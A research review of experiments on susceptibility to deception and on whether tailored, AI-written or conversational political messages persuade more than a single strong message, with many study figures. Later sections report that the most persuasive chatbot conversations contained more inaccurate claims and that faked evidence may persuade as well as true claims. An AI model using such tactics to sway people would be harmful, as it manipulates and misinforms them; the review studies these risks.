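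Education is a surprisingly poor predictor of susceptibility. In the five-country study, too, the relation was close to zero, with more educated people slightly more susceptible. *Online Health Misinformation Susceptibility Increases Health Risk Behaviors and Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2026 study from Greece, cites evidence that people with less education consume more misinformation, and that nurses with a master's degree or doctorate are less susceptible to false health claims. These nurses know a great deal about health, which might explain why their education helps on that topic when schooling in general hardly does. That would fit the survey of scams, in which knowing about the specific trick was so protective. Such expertise may not carry over to other topics, and Sultan and colleagues cite research in which objective-sounding language and official-looking websites swayed even professors.

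Analytic thinking is the most consistent predictor across these domains. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* cites earlier findings that people with higher cognitive reflection are less likely to ignore base rates or to judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. The evidence on intelligence is less clear. *Overemphasized “g”* describes its correlation with biases as low, while Berthet calls it moderate. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* summarizes one study in which intelligence was the only significant predictor of resistance to framing, and another in which knowledge of logical principles best predicted whether people detect biases.

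Sultan and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive reflection, who tend to think more carefully, were slightly more inclined to believe headlines that suited their party, though the researchers advise caution because the effect was small. A message tailored to voters' loyalties might therefore still work on those who are good at spotting ordinary falsehoods.

### A broad trait or separate weaknesses

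The studies of misinformation and digital deception suggest a broad trait, while the bias batteries suggest separate weaknesses. Some of this disagreement comes from test length. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.06 between the single questions described above, but as 0.24 between tests of 40 or 80 items with a reliability of 0.8, so researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same underlying trait. Sharing a format raises correlations, because attention, effort and habits of answering affect every task in which people judge whether something is true or genuine. Bias tasks differ much more in what people have to do.

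Method is unlikely to explain all of the results. The longer bias tests still correlate weakly, and the acceptance threshold and myside bias have no consistent connection with general traits even when researchers measure them reliably. The two bodies of research also measure different things. Judging headlines and emails depends on knowledge and careful reading, which help with many kinds of claim. Anchoring and framing tests measure how far an irrelevant detail shifts an answer, and it may shift even a well-informed person's answer.

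The evidence best fits a modest general ability to tell true from false, and weaknesses that depend on the topic, the trick and the person's loyalties. The main gap is that no large study has exposed the same people to many kinds of real deception, several times each, and recorded what they did.

### Screening raters and mixing them

If susceptibility were one broad trait, a developer could test applicants once and hire the most resistant as raters for every topic. The political study by Hubeny and colleagues gives an idea of how much this would help. Participants accepted 28% of the false headlines on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and these errors correlated at −0.31 with scores for actively open-minded thinking. If those scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of applicants would average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and accept about 22% of the false headlines.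 Applicants who wanted the job could also guess which answers on the questionnaire would earn a high score.

A test that uses the same kind of material raters will judge should work better. If its scores correlated at 0.7 with their later errors, hiring the best quarter would reduce the figure to about 15%. But if someone resisted misleading political headlines because they knew about politics, a high score on those headlines would be a poor reason to trust their judgment of medical advice.

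If people's weaknesses are separate, it makes sense instead to choose a mix of raters who are unlikely to all be misled by the same trick. Myside bias is the clearest case. No known personality test identifies people who have little of it, but a panel with members from both parties at least includes people inclined to doubt each side's claims. Demographic variety alone may help much less. In the meta-analysis, men and women were equally good at telling true from false headlines, as were people with more and less education, while workers from the online marketplace MTurk did considerably better than those from Lucid, another recruitment platform. A panel balanced by sex and education could still consist of people who know the same things and miss the same errors.

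## Survey experiments comparing tailored and single messages

Political scientists and psychologists have tested tailoring with fixed messages, such as a video or a paragraph of text, that people watch or read once before answering questions. Many of these experiments compare tailored messages with something weaker than the best single message, so they cannot measure the gain from tailoring.

### Similar effects on different groups of voters

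Tailoring has little to offer if a message moves everybody about equally. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, examined whether ads affected some groups of voters more than others during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They tested 49 ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks, a new sample of Americans watched one or two campaign ads, or a car insurance ad, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. The design stayed nearly the same throughout, so differences in method are unlikely to explain differences in results.

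On average, an ad moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points in the intended direction on a 1-to-5 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for people inside and outside the most contested states, and for attack ads and positive ads.

Democrats responded differently to the two sides' ads. Pro-Democratic ads changed their ratings by 0.11 points and pro-Republican ads by −0.03. For Republicans, the figures were 0.04 and 0.05. The difference among Democrats is a match effect, but campaigns can't exploit it because they can't change which side they support for each viewer.

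The effects were small, but the true effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments, which is larger than their average. The standard deviation rose to 0.15 points when Coppock and colleagues also divided people by party and type of state, and a formal test rejected the hypothesis that all these subgroup effects were equal. Tailoring could therefore multiply a tiny effect, though some of the variation presumably comes from the party match just described. For voting intentions, the standard deviation was about 2 points with or without the division into subgroups, so there was no such sign of match effects.

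The study also illustrates how easily chance can look like a real difference. In 59 tests of an ad with no effect, chance would produce about three statistically significant results, and the full set of estimates varied little more than sampling error would predict. Yet if journals had published only the significant effects on ratings, readers would have seen one ad that succeeded by more than half a point and three that backfired, one of them by nearly half a point. Theorists could have explained these results by the content of the ads, the timing or the audience.

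### Differences between advertisements

Estimating how much ads truly differ in strength takes far more data. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through the testing company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers could access every experiment in the archive, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

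| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The average for the 2020 presidential race is close to the 0.7 points from 2016, but the standard deviation is much lower than the 2 points Coppock and colleagues estimated. The two campaigns may have differed, but Coppock and colleagues' estimate is also much less precise because it comes from 59 fairly small experiments.

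A campaign can gain a lot from these differences without tailoring its ads. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the strongest of ten ads will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical ad. That would raise the effect from 2.3 to 4.6 points in the 2018 races and from 0.8 to about 1.3 in the 2020 presidential race, assuming the campaign could identify the strongest ad with certainty. Researchers who compare tailored ads with typical ones could therefore attribute to tailoring an improvement that the campaign would also get by sending everyone its strongest ad.

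Campaigns need to test ads to find the strongest one, and simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that they should sometimes spend more than 10% of their media budget on experiments. The team coded the ads for features that researchers or campaign staff expected to matter, such as a negative tone, new facts about a candidate or appeals to anger, and found that none of them reliably predicted success. Features associated with stronger effects in the 2018 races below presidential level were not associated with stronger effects in 2020. A theory of what persuades people may therefore fail to carry over from one election to the next, even though the same ad works about equally well on different people within a campaign. Coppock and colleagues showed some ads in several different weeks and found no significant change in their effects.

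### Choosing an advertisement for each viewer

The most direct test of tailoring with human-made ads is *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues. The university's account of the research, MIT News' *Study*, describes a design that imitates a campaign that first tests its ads and then sends them out. The ads concerned two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. The procedure had four steps:

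1. More than 23,000 people took part in a first round. Each either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video ads about it, and the researchers measured support for the policy.
2. A machine-learning model used these answers to estimate how well each ad worked on people with particular characteristics, such as their party, age or moral values.
3. For each person in a second round, the model picked the ad that it predicted would work best on someone with those characteristics. The researchers varied how many characteristics it could use, from one to four.
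4. More than 5,000 people took part in the second round. They were randomly given either the basic information, the ad that had done best overall in the first round, an ad picked at random, or the ad the model had picked for them.

Choosing each person's ad by a single characteristic of theirs was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best ad moved support by 5 points, for example, the targeted ads would have moved it by 8.5. Using more characteristics added nothing. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

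This is strong evidence for match effects, because the researchers compared tailored messages with the best single message and measured people's support for the policies. But a campaign that targets by party needs only two or three versions of its message, each sent to millions of people, so the messages are tailored to types of people rather than to individuals.

### False gains from noisy estimates

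The second round was essential because the false gains from noise described in the first section can be large. Suppose that ten messages each move everyone by exactly 5 points. An experimenter divides people into four equal subgroups and estimates each message's effect in each subgroup, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten estimates in a subgroup will average about 8.1 points, because the experimenter has selected the one with the largest positive error. Estimates for all four subgroups combined have a standard error of only 1 point, so the highest of those will average about 6.5 points. Tailoring will then appear to add about 1.5 points, even though its true benefit is zero.

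Real match effects do not remove the problem. Let m be the standard deviation of a subgroup's true responses across the ten messages, and let s be the standard error of each estimate. If the messages are equally strong overall, the one with the highest estimate in a subgroup exceeds the average message by

apparent advantage = 1.54·√(m² + s²)

true advantage = 1.54·m² / √(m² + s²)

More noise increases the apparent advantage and reduces the true one. The table shows what happens when m is 1 point and the experimenter divides the same participants into four or sixteen subgroups.

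| | Four subgroups (s = 2) | Sixteen subgroups (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single message, as estimated in the first sample | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Tailored messages, as estimated in the first sample | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| Best single message, in a fresh sample | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Tailored messages, in a fresh sample | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Tailoring adds 0.7 points with four subgroups and 0.4 with sixteen, but an experimenter relying on the first sample alone would estimate 1.9 and 4.8. A fresh sample corrects these estimates because the errors that made some messages look good in the first sample do not recur. It also corrects the estimate for the best single message.

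A fresh sample measures the effect of one particular rule for choosing messages, which can be well below what tailoring could achieve if every subgroup's true responses were known. In this example, tailoring with that knowledge could reach 6.5 points. The table also suggests two explanations for why extra characteristics added nothing in the study by Tappin and colleagues. Either most of the match effects depended on one characteristic, or there were further match effects that the model could not estimate well enough to use. If 1,000 people watch an ad, four yes-or-no characteristics divide them into 16 subgroups of about 62 people each, which makes each subgroup's response hard to estimate precisely. A model can reduce this imprecision by combining information from similar subgroups, but it can't eliminate it.

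More data would help, but campaigns have trouble getting it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see who bought its products and keep improving its targeting, while reliable information on how voters responded is much harder to get.

### Messages written by GPT-4

A language model can write a new message for each reader, so the sender no longer needs a stock of finished ads. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this on 8,587 people and four political issues. Participants first reported characteristics such as their age, gender and party. A control group then read no persuasive message, and everyone else read one of about 200 words by GPT-4, which was among the most capable models at the time. There were three kinds:

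- Accurate targeting: GPT-4 tailored the message to between one and nine of the reader's characteristics.
- False targeting: GPT-4 tailored it to characteristics the reader did not have.
- Best message: GPT-4 wrote it without any information about the reader.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people's opinions, relative to the control group.

| Issue | Accurate targeting | False targeting | Best message |
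|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Overall, accurately targeted messages did slightly worse than the best message, though the difference could be due to chance. Based on the published P value, tailoring could plausibly have done anything from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. An advantage of 70% would have been over 4 points, so the experiment rules out a gain of that size across these four issues. On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly weaker. Tailoring to more characteristics did not help here either. Each additional one changed the effect by a nonsignificant 0.13 points, and no single characteristic was more useful than the others.

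Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The strongest arguments on these issues may appeal to almost everyone, so tailoring replaces them with weaker ones. Or GPT-4's assumptions about what the various groups believe may have been wrong. Or those assumptions may have been right about the average member of a group but wrong about most individuals, which would make the messages sound like stereotypes. The last two explanations involve errors in the model's assumptions about people, so a better model might produce a gain from tailoring. Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how each group responded to each ad, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4's assumptions.

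The messages may also have been too similar. If every version of a message makes much the same case, the same people will tend to respond to all of them, so tailoring can add little. Participants noticed some tailoring, but not much. Those who read an accurately targeted message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the best message to say that their message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

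The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but this is weak evidence for targeting campaigns by age. Older people may have been easier to persuade in general. Age was also the only one of the six traits the researchers examined that showed a significant difference, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

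In a later experiment with messages written by language models, Argyle et al. (2025) similarly found that neither tailored messages nor messages that engaged people in a conversation were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that all the approaches moved people's opinions roughly 2.5 to 4 points toward the opposing side. So a language model can write a single text, without any information about the people who will read it, that moves many of them a few points on a political question.

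### Messages matched to personality

Psychologists who match messages to personality report more success. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 for pairs of iPhone ads aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants took a personality test and indicated on an 11-point scale which ad in each pair was more effective. In the larger of two studies, with 471 people, more extraverted people tended to favor the extraverted ad (standardized coefficient 0.29). The coefficients were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness to experience and zero for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

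If the two ads are equally popular overall and the scores follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.29 means that about 59% of people prefer the ad meant for their half of the population, compared with 50% by chance. For a coefficient of 0.16, the figure is 55%.

These ratings cannot show whether either ad would beat the best single message. An extravert might prefer the extraverted ad to the reserved one but like a plain ad better than both. The coefficient could also be positive if everyone preferred the extraverted ad and extraverts preferred it more strongly. Tailoring would then have no advantage over showing everyone the extraverted ad.

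Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied real political ads that had appeared on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored ten of them for how much they should appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated how persuasive they found each ad on a scale from 1 to 5 and took a test of openness. The researchers then calculated

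mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness score)|

where z expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from its average. The analysis separately accounts for how open each person is and how open each ad is, so it comes close to isolating a match effect. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for each unit of mismatch.

When Simchon and colleagues asked language models to rewrite ads for people high or low in openness, the effects were smaller than with real ads. The decline in persuasiveness was 0.03 for ads by ChatGPT and 0.01 for ads by GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result was not quite significant. Real ads differ in subject as well as style, which may be why matching them to people had a larger effect. The researchers calculate that removing a typical mismatch would move about 2,490 of every 100,000 people above the middle of the persuasiveness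 scale, but people who cross it have not necessarily changed their minds or their votes.

Warning people about microtargeting does not seem to remove its effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people ads that did or did not match their openness, and added a pop-up warning about microtargeting to some of the matching ads. In three studies of 432 to 669 people, participants rated matching ads as more persuasive, and the warning had no meaningful effect. Everyone in these studies was in the top or bottom 30% for openness, so the results provide little evidence about the 40% in the middle, whom matching would affect least.

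Researchers disagree about how informative such ratings are. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. But Carrella and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, even if the people who rate a message as persuasive are the ones it moves, the messages with the highest ratings may not be the ones that move people most, which is what a sender choosing between messages needs to know. They respond that newer studies, which followed people over time, support the use of ratings. Their own scale includes statements such as "Overall, I like this ad", and someone can like an ad without changing their view of the policy it promotes.

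In a letter about the GPT-4 experiment, Teeny and Matz objected that its messages were not personalized enough, and that it used simple demographic facts where their own research used detailed psychological characteristics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept the first point and deny having concluded that personalization cannot work. They reject the objection to demographic facts because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and because campaigns can actually obtain such facts about voters. They also point out that they measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite did not.

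Both sides could be right, because personality may affect how people receive a message even if demographic tailoring has no benefit. An experimenter could settle the question by matching messages to personality, comparing them with the strongest of many pretested messages, and measuring people's opinions of the policy instead of the ad.

### The choice of comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. The GPT-4 experiment, for example, included three comparisons. Its tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points compared with no message, and were about 55% more effective than mismatched messages but about 22% less effective than the best message. If the researchers had used only one of these comparisons, they could have reported a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

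Another common baseline is the average message. For *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) showed people one of five ads against Joe Biden during the 2020 US presidential campaign. Some participants saw a random ad, and a model trained on their answers chose the ad for the others. According to slides on the experiment, *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, targeting reduced the share of people who intended to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points. But if one ad was much stronger than the rest, sending it to everybody would also have beaten a random choice. Chance may also have contributed to the figure, which is surprisingly large given that the average presidential ad in the Swayable archive moved votes by 0.8 points that year and ads differed little in strength.

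Comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones creates a different problem, because a bad match can do harm. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, found evidence of this in Britain. They built climate policy messages from interchangeable parts, including an emotional opening, a promised benefit and policies for five areas such as transport and housing. People in a representative sample repeatedly chose between two random combinations. The researchers used these choices to assemble one message from the most popular parts and to train a model that predicted which combination each person would like.

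They then tested the messages on a separate sample. The single broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52% and clearly outperformed the individually fitted ones, which did better only among people who already favored climate action. Support also fell more among people who saw a message they were predicted to dislike than it rose among people who saw one they were predicted to like. Comparing only those two groups would have made tailoring look powerful, even though most of the difference came from the drop in support among the first group. Someone who wants to turn people against a policy could deliberately show them messages they are predicted to dislike.

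| Tailored messages compared with | What the difference includes | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The whole effect of the message, tailored or not | 4.8 points (Hackenburg and Margetts) |
| An average message | The match, plus the advantage of using stronger messages | 7.1 points fewer votes for Biden (Jacobs-Harukawa) |
| A mismatched message | The benefit of a good match, plus the harm of a bad one | 1.7 points, not significant (Hackenburg and Margetts); higher ratings for matching ads (Carrella and colleagues) |
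| The best single message | The gain from tailoring | About 70% more effect in one setting, less in another (MIT News); 1.4 points less, not significant (Hackenburg and Margetts); less effect overall (Sorace and colleagues) |

The results in the last row conflict, perhaps partly because the studies chose their tailored messages in different ways. Tappin and colleagues chose ads by how far each had moved similar people's opinions. Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4's assumptions about what similar people believe. Sorace and colleagues predicted which messages people would prefer, but people may prefer a message because they already agree with it, in which case it can't change their opinion much. The studies also chose the single "best" message differently. Tappin and colleagues used the winner of a large pretest, Sorace and colleagues combined the most popular parts, and Hackenburg and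 Margetts used whatever GPT-4 wrote without information about the reader. If a pretest of many such GPT-4 messages had found a stronger one, tailoring would have compared even less favorably.

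## Experiments with persuasive AI in conversation

The sender of a fixed message can tailor it only to what they know in advance, but a chatbot can also react to what the person has just written. If h is the conversation so far and d is the data the chatbot received beforehand, its next reply is π(h, d), where π is its policy, as with the adversaries that steered players through rewards. Without h, the chatbot can only send a tailored message like those in the previous section. Without d, it starts with no information about the person, but it can still ask what worries them and build on the answer.

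Experiments can easily confuse universal exploits with personalized ones. If giving a chatbot personal data makes it little more persuasive, participants may have revealed the same information by answering its questions. If a conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does, that may be because it was longer and contained more arguments, not because it was tailored to them.

### A large test in Britain

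*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments. British adults recruited online rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments collected 76,977 such responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. They covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten, and they averaged seven turns, or nine minutes.

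The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, its training and whether it had data about the participant, so readers can compare the effect of personal data with the effects of the other three factors on the same scale.

| Change | Points added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Instructing it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
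| Letting a reward model choose its replies (open models) | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Letting a reward model choose its replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Using ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |

Conversations in which the chatbot had no personal data moved people by 8.5 points, and adding the data made the conversations about 5% more effective. In these experiments, the equivalent of the best single message for everyone is the best single instruction, given to the chatbot regardless of who it is talking to. Instructing the chatbot to use facts increased its effect five times as much as giving it information about the participant.

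### Personal data given beforehand

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. In the first experiment, they put each participant's initial rating and explanation of it into the chatbot's instructions. In the second, they also trained models on earlier conversations paired with such information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the second and third, they gave the same information to a reward model that chose among possible replies.

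Across combinations of experiment, model type and training, the 11 estimates of what personal data added range from −0.20 to 0.94 points. They vary no more than chance would produce if the true value were always 0.43, so no method clearly made better use of personal data than the others. The average is about 0.7 points where a reward model chose the replies and 0.4 where it didn't, a difference well within sampling error.

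The researchers take this as support for theories in which different people respond to political messages in much the same way. That is reasonable, but match effects could exist even if the AI failed to use them. As the previous section showed, a sender who guesses wrongly about what suits a person may do no better than one who doesn't guess. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of tailoring messages to the participant's replies, because the version without data could read those too.

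*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports the best-known result in favor of personal data. In the experiment, 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between people (95% interval 26% to 161%). An 81% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to 64%. Without the details, GPT-4's lead over human opponents was smaller and not statistically significant.

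The 81% figure therefore compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters. The benefit of the data is instead the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Such a difference could easily be due to chance even when one estimate is statistically significant and the other is not. The experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personal data or one as small as that found in Britain.

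*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. The topic was immigration in one experiment, with 1,862 Americans, and politics in school classrooms in the other, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view, if they had one. Some participants read a single generic message. Others read a single message that GPT-4 wrote after seeing their age, religion, income, party and other details, which it was told not to mention openly.

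An analysis of the texts suggests why tailoring did not clearly help. Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, then compared the summaries by meaning. The messages GPT-4 tailored differed from the generic ones in wording and presentation, but their central arguments largely overlapped. An experiment to test whether different arguments suit different people would have to make sure that the arguments differed in substance.

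In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether personalization made chatbots more persuasive during Poland's 2025 presidential election. The chatbots argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, and 2,118 people rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. With the standard, personalized chatbot, the groups hearing arguments for each candidate ended up 9.9 points apart. Removing personalization reduced the gap by 1.6 points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. Personalization could therefore account for more than half of the chatbot's influence or for none of it, although the result is often summarized as no effect.

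Two other results from Poland hint that the data mattered to some people. Removing personalization weakened the effect more among those who already leaned toward Nawrocki, though this difference was barely significant (P = 0.046). Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard chatbot that favored him raised how likely people said they were to vote by 4.4 points relative to the one that opposed him. This effect was 5.2 points lower without personalization, so it disappeared. However, it was also 3.6 and 6.0 points lower with two other altered versions, one of which avoided facts. All three comparisons used the same group of people who had talked to the standard chatbot, so if that group's result was high by luck, every alteration would seem to reduce the effect.

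These experiments conflict less than their headline results appear to. The British estimate of 0.43 points is by far the most precise, and Argyle and colleagues and Lin and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

### How a reward model chose the replies

The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* predicted changes of opinion, unlike those that developers usually train on raters' preferences. It worked as follows:

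1. The researchers cut each of 56,283 earlier conversations short at every turn. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuaded the participant would be at the end. To stop it from memorizing accidents of the data, they also had it predict other things, such as the participant's next message.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment.
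3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

Suppose that the true effects of the possible replies at some turn have a standard deviation of s, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects. If both follow a bell curve, the chosen reply beats an average one by

gain = c · r · s

where c is 1.63 for 12 replies and 1.87 for 20. With made-up values of 0.5 points for s and 0.4 for r, each choice among 12 replies would gain 0.33 points. If the gains simply added up, seven turns would yield 2.3 points, about what the researchers observed with open models. The formula also shows why they gained less with commercial models. The researchers suggest that such models write more consistent replies, which makes s smaller and leaves the reward model little to choose between.

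The reward model's success is evidence that what persuades some people also persuades others, because the model learned from conversations with many people and its choices then worked on different people. The earlier conversations would have been of little use if persuasion depended on each person's private quirks. The model also had little data on what works on whom for a given issue. About 26,000 of the earlier conversations covered the broad set of issues used in the later experiments, fewer than 40 per issue. What the model learned must mostly have applied across topics as well as across people.

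Personal data explains only a small part of the gain. Half of the conversations that used a reward model also gave it data about the participant. Subtracting the data's contribution leaves about 1.9 points of the 2.3-point gain for open models.

But the reward model's input also included the conversation so far. It may have learned, for example, that a reply about cost works well after someone has complained about taxes. In that case, the successful replies would differ from person to person, but the rule for choosing them would transfer. The experiments can't distinguish such a rule from a general preference for certain kinds of reply, because the reward model never selected replies without access to what the participant had written.

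The researchers also tried a cruder way of learning from success, training models to imitate about 9,000 conversations after which people had moved further than their initial views and background would predict. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The way they picked the conversations may be part of the reason. People can move further than expected because the chatbot argued well, but also because they are easily persuaded or answered carelessly, and imitating the chatbot reproduces only the good arguing.

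### Information and accuracy

The most successful tactics all put more checkable claims into the conversation. Across the eight instructions the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The instruction to use facts produced the most claims, averaging 22 per conversation in the third experiment, compared with 4 when the chatbot was simply told to be persuasive. The reward model also added about one claim per conversation with open models.

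Lin and colleagues tested the same idea by telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, their two groups had ended up 10.0 points apart on a scale of preference between the candidates for prime minister, and this instruction shrank the gap by 5.9 points. In Poland, it shrank a 9.9-point gap by 7.7 points. Both reductions were far larger than chance would explain, unlike the reduction from removing personalization.

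Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also attribute AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the speed with which it supplies large quantities of information. Coached human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. An advantage in speed and quantity requires no knowledge of the individual. But the limits would also have left the AI less room to answer each person's objections in detail, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of information.

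A technique that works on most people may still depend on which model uses it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four chatbots an instruction to use facts, which had worked in Britain, and compared it with a plain instruction. Their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, measured how many more people took the chatbot's side than in a control group. For immigration, the increase was 19.6 percentage points with the factual instruction and 21.0 with the plain one; for the minimum wage, it was 13.9 and 13.3. Across both issues, GPT-4.1 did much worse with the factual instruction (12.7 points) than with the plain one (17.1). Over both of their experiments, the factual instruction helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT.

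When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. In the British experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to use facts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

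The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the combination of model, instruction, training and data. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

Persuasion and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions. The reward model made open models more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It increased the persuasiveness of the commercial models in the third experiment by 0.8 points and left their accuracy practically unchanged. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without a significant change in persuasion.

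It is also unclear whether the false claims helped persuade people. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. The researchers tested this directly by telling one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than a model told to use facts. However, its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so the test was too weak to show that false claims don't help.

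The results suggest that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones. If so, people are responding to the appearance of evidence, which anyone who can't check the claims has to rely on. Faking that appearance would be a good candidate for a universal exploit. But as noted in the first section, the study did not measure whether anyone's opinion ended up further from what the evidence supports.

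### What conversation adds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the chatbot. Messages by GPT-4o shifted their views by 6.1 points, and messages by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models shifted views by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. The researchers report these differences as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is closer to 48% of 6.1.

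Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. One group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its position, and their views shifted about as much as those of the groups that read a single message. With another group, GPT-4 conducted a motivational interview, a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. This was the least persuasive approach, and it had no significant effect on views about immigration.

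Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- Argyle and colleagues had only about 300 people in each group and could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. Their messages moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, so a lead of 41 to 52% would have been between 1 and 2 points. They could easily have missed it.
- They used an older model and two of the most divisive issues in American politics, on which participants had probably heard most of the arguments.
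- They told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, and ordinary citizens don't usually recite statistics. In the motivational interview, it offered no new information at all.

The small groups alone could explain most of the disagreement, but given the other differences, conversation probably helps more in some settings than in others.

Even where conversation persuades people more than a static message does, the cause may not be adaptation. Conversation can also provide more information, but that effect looks too small to explain its 2.9-point lead over 200-word messages in the British result with GPT-4o. In a comparable set of conversations, GPT-4o made about three checkable claims each. At 0.30 points per claim, these would add about 0.9 points even if the messages had contained none. The rest of the lead could come from answering a person's objections,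 but also from arguments that contain no checkable facts, the extra minutes of attention, or politeness toward a conversation partner.

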